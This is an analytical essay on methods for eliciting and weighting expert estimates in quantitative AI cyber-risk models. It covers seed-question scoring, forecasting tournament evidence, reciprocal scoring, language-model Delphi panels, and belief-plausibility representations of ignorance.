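For a cyber risk model, seed questions could come from four sources: an unpublished benchmark run, a trial comparing people with and without AI, a quarterly count of ransomware victims and an insurer's claims. If the correlation is 0.5, three questions from each would be worth more than twice as much as twelve benchmark questions. Adding three questions from a fifth source, for fifteen in total, would bring the effective number to about ten and a half. At the same correlation, the sixteen average scores from the trial of biology novices would be worth about four.

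Some evidence suggests that forecasts from different sources miss in different directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In the laboratory trial, most forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices.

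Forecasts for different benchmarks are not always wrong together either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, one of which it overestimated. On Cybench it was 20 percentage points too low. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI guesses that some expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. So a correlation of 0.5 may be too high for some sets of benchmarks, though the one large error was on Cybench, the hacking test SaferAI used to describe AI capability to its experts.

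The table's figures are still optimistic, because the sources are unlikely to be fully independent. A sudden improvement in AI would raise benchmark scores and trial results, and perhaps ransomware counts too. Mixing sources can also make the seeds less relevant. Analysts usually choose seeds close to the target to keep them relevant, which is often why the seeds share a cause. Questions about insurance claims, publications and carbon capture would be nearly independent of one another, but most would have nothing to do with whether an attacker can break into a hospital.

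### Rescoring published studies

Calleo also recalculated scores for 45 published studies, which had 453 experts in total and 7 to 21 seeds each. Most of these studies lacked the details needed to estimate how related their seeds were, so Calleo tried several assumed values. When the seeds were treated as independent, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05, compared with 53% when the seeds were counted as half as many independent questions. Related questions could therefore explain part of the well-known finding that experts are badly calibrated, but most of it remains even after this large correction.

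The weights changed less than the scores, because the same expert usually scored best. But if ten seeds counted as only eight, more than 5% of the weight moved from one expert to another in 29% of the studies. If the seeds counted as half their number, this happened in 44% of the studies, and a different expert received the most weight in 9%.

Calleo could estimate the dependence for three studies because their seed questions covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. Of the published studies, these three are the most similar to a set of AI benchmark questions.

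| Subject | Experts scored | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 15 | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 8 | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 6 | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

In the political violence study, all fifteen experts had scored below 0.001, and the panel still scored poorly after the correction. In the oil study, one expert had received all the weight with a score of 0.011. The correction raised that score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight, but the second expert again received no weight when Calleo measured relatedness by region alone.

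Calleo points out that if the truth lands above most of an expert's medians, one set of answers cannot show whether the world took an unusual turn or the expert always guesses too low. Better statistics cannot remove this problem. For AI, an analyst mainly wants to know whether a sceptical expert always guesses too low. Repeating the exercise over several years would help, because an unusual year should not keep recurring.

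The same problem weakens some of the evidence that performance weights beat equal weights on held-out seeds. If analysts split related seeds at random, the same surprise affects both halves, and an expert who happened to guess its direction correctly scores well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together in the split.

### Did accurate forecasters see more risk, or less?

Even after solving all these problems, an analyst might not know whether accuracy on seed questions predicts accuracy on the risk parameters. The largest source of direct evidence is the 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran partly to test whether short-term accuracy correlates with particular views about long-term risk. Its 38 resolved questions, out of 172, covered subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI.

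The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing between the groups would have.

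Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Scores on such questions mostly reward people who expect little change. An AI risk model needs estimates of how much a new tool will change criminals' behaviour, so an expert who habitually expects little change could do well on the seed questions but misjudge the risk parameters.

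The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of risk than the least accurate quarter. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's 2023 announcement, participants who did better on an earlier measure gave lower estimates of risk, but that measure tested how well they predicted other people's forecasts rather than events.

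Forecasting skill may still carry over to risk estimates despite the zero correlation, because nobody knows which risk estimates were right. Skilled forecasters could be better judges of long-term risk and still disagree as much as everyone else does. Scores based on 38 questions are also noisy, which would hide a modest relationship. The result does show that weighting people by these scores would have left the tournament's risk estimates roughly where they were. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the best scorers on the twelve questions gave a lower estimate of outbreak risk than the whole panel did.

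The tournament's forecasts on biological risk show why short-term questions may be so uninformative. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for several specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks. Yet the experts put the chance that disease would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.012%, about 84 times lower. Only seven experts answered the final survey, so their figure is shaky. If a gap of this kind is real, scoring both groups on the specific routes would reveal almost nothing about which group was right about the overall risk. Williams suggests that one group may not have connected its estimates with each other, or that the experts had other routes in mind that the tournament's questions did not cover.

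EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration over many ordinary questions evidently does not guarantee good calibration on the important ones.

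### A disagreement that questions before 2030 would barely narrow

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find questions that would directly settle a dispute about risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

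The disagreement hardly changed. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best questions the participants found to close the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point out of twenty. This figure is an average over the possible answers, so a question with a one in ten chance of halving the gap, and no effect otherwise, would get the same figure. An answer that would sway both sides may therefore exist, but the participants did not expect to see it by 2030.

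This matters less for seed questions than it may seem. The participants wanted questions whose answers were evidence about the catastrophe itself. A seed question doesn't need to provide such evidence, because it is meant to test the person who answers it. The speed at which harmless particles settle on grass is not evidence about whether a reactor will fail, but the nuclear project could use it to learn which experts gave well-calibrated ranges.

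An AI risk model also needs estimates of much nearer-term quantities than the fate of humanity in 2100. The success rate of extortion gangs next year, for example, is closer to what researchers can measure now. But the collaboration does rule out, at least for its participants, that a few years of resolved questions will make people agree and so remove the need to weight their estimates.

### The first results from a standing panel

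The institute's largest source of potential seed questions is a panel it surveys monthly. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its purpose as mapping what such people believe about AI and why. The panel began in 2025, and events have already outpaced several of its forecasts.

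The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

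In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and only about 20 minutes below the other two, with seven months of the year left.

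The panel also predicted when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small. Even if the institute is right, the question remains open because it asks when AI will overtake superforecasters.

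These results are useful as a warning about AI forecasts in general, but the questions would make poor seed questions. All three concern how fast AI improves, and all three answers came early or look likely to. An expert who always expects rapid progress would do well on every one. An analyst who used them to weight a panel would therefore favour experts who expect rapid progress, and those experts may or may not have good judgement about criminals.

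### What a good score measures

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a disagreement between critics and defenders of the classical model over what seed scores measure. The critics Bolger and Rowe hold that seeds mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty in numbers. Suppose the seeds ask how many victims ransomware groups will list next quarter. Someone who knows little about ransomware, but notices how much the figure varies and gives a suitably wide range, can outscore an investigator who knows the gangs well but is overconfident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to think this advantage would carry over to questions that only the investigator understands.

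Cooke replies that the weights are meant to identify good calibration, not knowledge. A risk model needs ranges that contain the true value as often as stated, and an investigator whose 90% ranges miss half the time will damage the model however much they know. Cooke sees no reason to think that someone who is well calibrated on the seed questions will be poorly calibrated on the target questions.

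Each side relies on the lack of evidence for the other, and the existing evidence does not settle the matter. Cooke and his colleagues shuffled answers within panels, and their results support his view because they showed that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others across a set of seeds. But those seeds all came from the same field. The Dutch weather forecasters were less well calibrated when forecasting more than 12 hours ahead, which suggests that calibration depends partly on the kind of question. Rae and Alexander cite research in which experts gave narrower ranges than lay people on unfamiliar problems but were no more accurate, apparently because they thought their knowledge still applied. If so, the investigator may be well calibrated on next quarter's victims but badly overconfident about attackers who have a future AI system.

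Rae and Alexander raise the deeper question of whether anyone is an expert in estimating safety risk. They consider three possible sources of expertise: private information, an understanding of causes, and a general talent for forecasting. Private information is little help with rare accidents, because even specialists have seen too few of them. In a study designed around insurance underwriters' daily work, the underwriters estimated death rates only slightly better than lay people. A talent for forecasting does seem to exist, but researchers found it mostly through questions about current affairs. They can identify it only from past performance, and disasters are too rare to provide enough of a track record.

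Rae and Alexander accept that an understanding of causes may justify trusting experts, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". They contrast predicting how a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the planet with predicting how governments will respond. People also need feedback to become good at judging anything, so experience doesn't improve their skill if they never learn the outcomes.

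This distinction sorts the parameters of an AI risk model fairly well. A security specialist whom companies hire to attack their own networks finds out after every job which steps worked, so accuracy on seed questions about hacking trials may well carry over to estimates of the chance that a step succeeds. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on how many people would take up extortion if an AI system made it easy. If nobody has expertise in that question, even good seed questions can't identify experts on it.

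Weighting experts by their scores makes estimates less accurate where those scores do not carry over, because it loses the benefit of averaging. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight, the usual cut-off concentrated the weight until the panel was worth only about 1.2 to 1.5 experts. If each expert's errors were independent and equally large, the average of eight people would have a typical error about a third the size of one person's, while an average over 1.3 people would have an error nearly nine-tenths the size. Real experts share many errors, so the true loss would be smaller, but weighting would bring no gain to offset it.

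The same simulations show how much weighting helps when scores do carry over, because Calleo drew the new questions from the same field and left the experts' skills unchanged. Weights with no cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual cut-off, the reduction was at most about 6%, and some panels did slightly worse than with equal weights. Correcting the scores for related seeds made little difference to accuracy and sometimes reduced it slightly. An analyst who doubts that scores carry over could therefore drop the cut-off and apply performance weights only to parameters that resemble the seeds, such as the chance that a step succeeds. For the number of attackers, the analyst could weight the experts equally.

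## Ways to check estimates when no answer will arrive

Giving experts equal weight is a reasonable default for a parameter such as the number of attackers, but it does not test their estimates. An analyst can look for errors by repeating the elicitation with a different panel or by scoring experts against one another, and can show readers how much the result depends on which experts they trust.

### Language models as panel members

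Repeating a human panel is slow and expensive. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its one scenario with human experts cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Lorenz and Fritz reran the same elicitation with language models in about eleven minutes, for $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

The procedure copies the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. One language model plays five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gets the same briefing and writes an estimate with reasons. Another copy of the model summarises the answers without attributing them, and the five revise their estimates. The final estimate is the mean or median of the revised ones.

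Nobody can check the answers to the target questions, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass. The main test was to estimate an AI agent's hidden benchmark score from other agents' scores. They ran it on BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym (a set of 1,507 real software flaws). Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and a typical error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the visible scores. Memory does not seem to explain this, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall Cybench scores without seeing the other agents' scores.

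The BountyBench correlation of about 0.96 partly reflects differences in difficulty between types of task. Agents patched between 25% and 90% of the flaws but detected at most 12.5%, so anyone who knows patching is easier will get a high correlation. Predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71.

The ranges were much worse than the estimates, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges rather than 90% ranges, and they warn against treating them as calibrated. But a risk model needs calibrated ranges. An expert whose 90% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time would usually fail the classical model's test, even with only ten seed questions.

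#### Benchmark scores and attack probabilities

Lorenz and Fritz also removed information to see what the estimates depended on. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. It is negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so guesses near that average are lower when the true score is higher. Most of the accuracy came back once the panel knew the agents' names. One panelist, for example, placed GPT-4o at about 30% because it seemed stronger than a model that scored 22.5% and weaker than one that scored 38%.

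This is good evidence that language models can place a known system among its neighbours, but weak evidence that they can estimate an attacker's chance of success, because no table lists the measured success rates of nineteen similar gangs. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents shown, and AI risk models mostly concern systems better than any that experts have seen. Passing the benchmark test is therefore necessary for trusting a panel's estimates about attacks, but not sufficient.

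#### Agreement with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz next compared the language models' estimates with those of SaferAI's human panels. In the pilot, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. So the models' estimates were closer to those of Group A, which expected more uplift, but nobody knows whether that group was right.

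In the ransomware scenario, the models' probability estimates were close to those of the nine human experts. Murray and colleagues found the same when they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five expert roles. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Part of the agreement probably arises because humans and models started from the same figures for a world without AI, and no probability can exceed 100%.

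They agreed much less about counts. The table gives the median answers Lorenz and Fritz report for attackers whose AI system can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the first two.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

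An analyst who used Opus 4.1 would expect about 19 times as many attacks as one who used GPT-5.1. SaferAI's estimators, which also ran on an Anthropic model, instead gave counts up to 70% below the human ones. The two teams used different prompts, so the choice of model may not fully explain the difference. A language-model panel can give estimates far above or far below those of the same human experts on the parameters that most need a second opinion.

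Both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels listed the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market for ransomware. But GPT-5.1 roughly tripled the number and Opus 4.1 multiplied it by about 18, so the written reasons did not show which count was better.

Five roles played by one model are also much less independent than five experts. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists had read the summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from disagreement between models.

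Narrow ranges can distort a risk estimate even when the best guess is sound. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $5 million but could range from $1 million to $50 million, with an average of $11.8 million. If a language model keeps the $5 million but gives a range of $3 million to $8 million for attackers with AI, the average falls to $5.2 million, and AI appears to more than halve the damage. Murray and colleagues think something like this helps explain why two of their nine scenarios, government espionage and ransomware against large companies, showed less harm with AI than without. The models had also reasoned that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers.

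An analyst can find some errors without knowing any answers, because the estimates contradict each other. SaferAI's LLMs sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one, although the prompt stated that the AI system could do both. Human experts rarely did this, perhaps because they saw all the tasks side by side and knew their estimates should rise with difficulty.

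#### A badly worded question

Language models are more clearly useful for testing the questions. In its worksheet, SaferAI stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average, then asked for the average ransom. The human experts started from $550,000. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's language-model panels, four of the five panelists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The fifth panelist in the Opus 4.1 panel had read the question as SaferAI intended, but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' answers.

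Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, and every estimate for the easiest task then came within 6% of $550,000. The ambiguity in the original wording would have changed expected ransom payments by a factor of more than three, and a rerun costing a few dollars revealed it. An analyst could run such a test before the human experts see the questions.

#### The ice sheets again

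Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2019 ice-sheet study. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human panel's 120. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements from after 2018, in which each ice sheet's contribution to sea level was within 0.2 millimetres of the earlier trend. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A few years close to the trend are weak evidence about whether Antarctic ice will become unstable in the next century, so that fall of a fifth may well be too large. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right. Rerunning a panel can show whether its estimates respond to new evidence, but not whether they change by the right amount.

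### Scoring experts against each other

An analyst can also score human experts on how well they predict other people's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups that work separately. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer themselves.

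Rewarding forecasters for agreeing could also lead them to settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three choose the same answer, none of them gains by changing it. The low-effort answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the serious work, and if serious work leads everyone to the same number. The second condition is doubtful for AI risk, because SaferAI's two pilot groups both thought hard about the same question and ended at 58% and 33%.

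In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting other people's forecasts, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group that received neither score. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate forecasters as well as scoring against real outcomes does. But measuring accuracy required questions with real answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about questions without them.

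The second study was closer to the problem of estimating uplift. Skilled forecasters predicted how thirteen US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues asked them to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Otherwise, forecasters might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when deaths are already high. A question about AI uplift can use the same wording to stop experts from treating a capable AI system as a sign of other changes in the world. The two groups ranked the policies similarly, and Karger and colleagues consider the rankings sound in hindsight. This too is a judgement, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without each policy.

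*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using such scores for questions about human extinction, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly, if at all.

#### Rewards for agreement

One objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for agreeing. It would probably have given the lowest rank to the one expert on the nuclear dry-deposition panel who avoided the others' error. Karger and colleagues themselves cite a proof by Waggoner and Chen that paying two people for giving similar answers brings out what both know. Such a rule does not reward knowledge that only one of them has.

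Karger and colleagues reply that large groups make private knowledge rare. Suppose an expert has found an important article, and each member of the other group has a 10% chance of finding it too. If that group has 50 people, the chance that none of them finds it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the expert should use the article. But SaferAI's ransomware panel had only nine members. If it were split into groups of four and five, the chance that nobody in the other group had seen the article would be 59% to 66%, and the expert would do better to ignore it.

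Other peer-prediction rules also score people by comparing answers within a group. In the psychologist Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so they should expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common that opinion is, which makes an honest answer their best choice. A minority view can score well if the group expected it to be even rarer.

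Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. The method would help if experts were misreporting their beliefs, for example to please an employer, but it would do little to correct honest mistakes, which are the more likely problem on an AI risk panel.

Being good at predicting opinions may also be a different skill from being good at predicting events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of long-term risk, but accuracy on real events was not linked to lower estimates. Giving more weight to participants who predicted others' forecasts well would therefore have lowered the panel's risk estimates, without evidence that those participants were better at predicting events.

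### Showing how much the choice of expert matters

When there is no score to show which experts to trust, the analyst can report the results that follow from trusting each one. That requires publishing every expert's answers, as SaferAI did for its pilot. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to find where people disagree. Lorenz and Fritz could make their comparisons only because SaferAI had released individual estimates, and they note that few studies release both individual estimates and briefing materials.

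In the earlier hospital case, expected harm without AI was $20 million a year. Two experts agree that with an AI system 8% of attempts would succeed and each success would still cost $2 million, but one expects 300 attempts a year and the other expects 3,000.

First expert: 300 × 0.08 × $2 million = $48 million

Second expert: 3,000 × 0.08 × $2 million = $480 million

The analyst then combines the two results under several sets of weights. Two of the rows use calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.31, which correspond to two and three misses on ten seed questions, and assume the experts' ranges are equally narrow.

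| Weights | Expected harm per year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| First expert alone | $48 million | $28 million |
| First expert scores 0.83, second 0.31 | $165 million | $145 million |
| Equal weights | $264 million | $244 million |
| First expert scores 0.31, second 0.83 | $363 million | $343 million |
| Second expert alone | $480 million | $460 million |

Under equal weights, 91% of the expected harm comes from the second expert's answer. The combined estimate is the same as if there were 1,650 attempts a year, a number neither expert expects. The estimate is more than twice as high if the first expert misses one extra seed question than if the second does.

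The table may still be enough for a decision. Suppose a regulator wants to act if expected harm exceeds $100 million a year. The estimate stays above that threshold unless the first expert gets at least 88% of the weight, so the regulator only needs to decide whether there is a strong case for trusting the first expert about seven times as much as the second. If the threshold were $250 million, almost any change in the weights could reverse the decision, and the regulator would know not to rely on the estimate.

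Reweighting can't reveal a mistake that both experts share, and the 8% success rate could be one. It also can't test the equation itself. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader objected that experts who agree about narrow facts may still disagree about total risk, because they disagree about how the facts fit together. For example, very profitable attacks might attract many more attackers, and heavy losses might make companies improve their defences. SaferAI's equation includes neither effect. The reader would rather ask experts for their estimates of total risk directly.

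SaferAI's researchers replied that experts who estimate the total may each be imagining a different scenario. The researchers said they hope to use both methods in future. Publishing both sets of estimates, as the worm survey did, would be worth the extra questions. If the direct estimates fall far outside the range in a table like the one above, no choice of weights can explain the gap.

### Stating ignorance separately from probability

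Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6. At least two sides are blank, so its plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between belief and plausibility is your ignorance about the other three sides.

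An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the certainty that it will happen, and plausibility is belief plus ignorance. Lohn calculates probability by dividing belief by the sum of the two certainties.

An analyst can apply this to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about an epidemic in 2028. Two forecasters might both give a probability of 0.3%, one with certainties of 0.003 for and 0.997 against and no ignorance, the other with 0.00003 for, 0.00997 against and ignorance of 0.99. An epidemic is 0.3% plausible for the first forecaster but 99% plausible for the second, because the second has hardly any evidence either way.

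Combining several experts this way is harder, because the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If each puts the rest of their confidence on no catastrophe, the weight on both expecting one is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the weight on both expecting none is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average, suits experts who have read the same evidence.

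| What the analyst assumes about the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant about the rest | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certain about the rest | Dempster's | 4% | 4% |
| Certain about the rest | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certain about the rest, but only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 8% | 58% |
| Certain about the rest, but only 30% reliable | Yager's | 8% | 59% |
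| Certain about the rest, but only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5% | 75% |

Depending on the rule used to combine them, the same two opening answers give a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Dempster's and Yager's rules treat each expert as independent evidence, which is why two experts who say 15% and 20% can produce a combined figure of 4%. Specialists in AI risk read many of the same papers, so their estimates are not independent and pooling is usually safer. Lohn accepts that the variety of rules and their occasional paradoxes are a serious shortcoming, and that experts may be less accurate with these quantities because they have had less practice with them.

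The proposal helps most with single events, such as a catastrophe. Lohn notes that computer intrusions are common enough that ordinary statistics are often appropriate. When experts estimate a success rate of 8%, with a 90% range from 1% to 40%, the range already describes their uncertainty about the rate, and the rate describes the chance that an attack succeeds.

A risk model also cannot use the extra numbers directly. The two forecasters' estimates of 0.3% imply the same expected deaths, however little the second forecaster knows. But the value of more research differs, because it could change the second forecaster's estimate a lot and should hardly change the first's.
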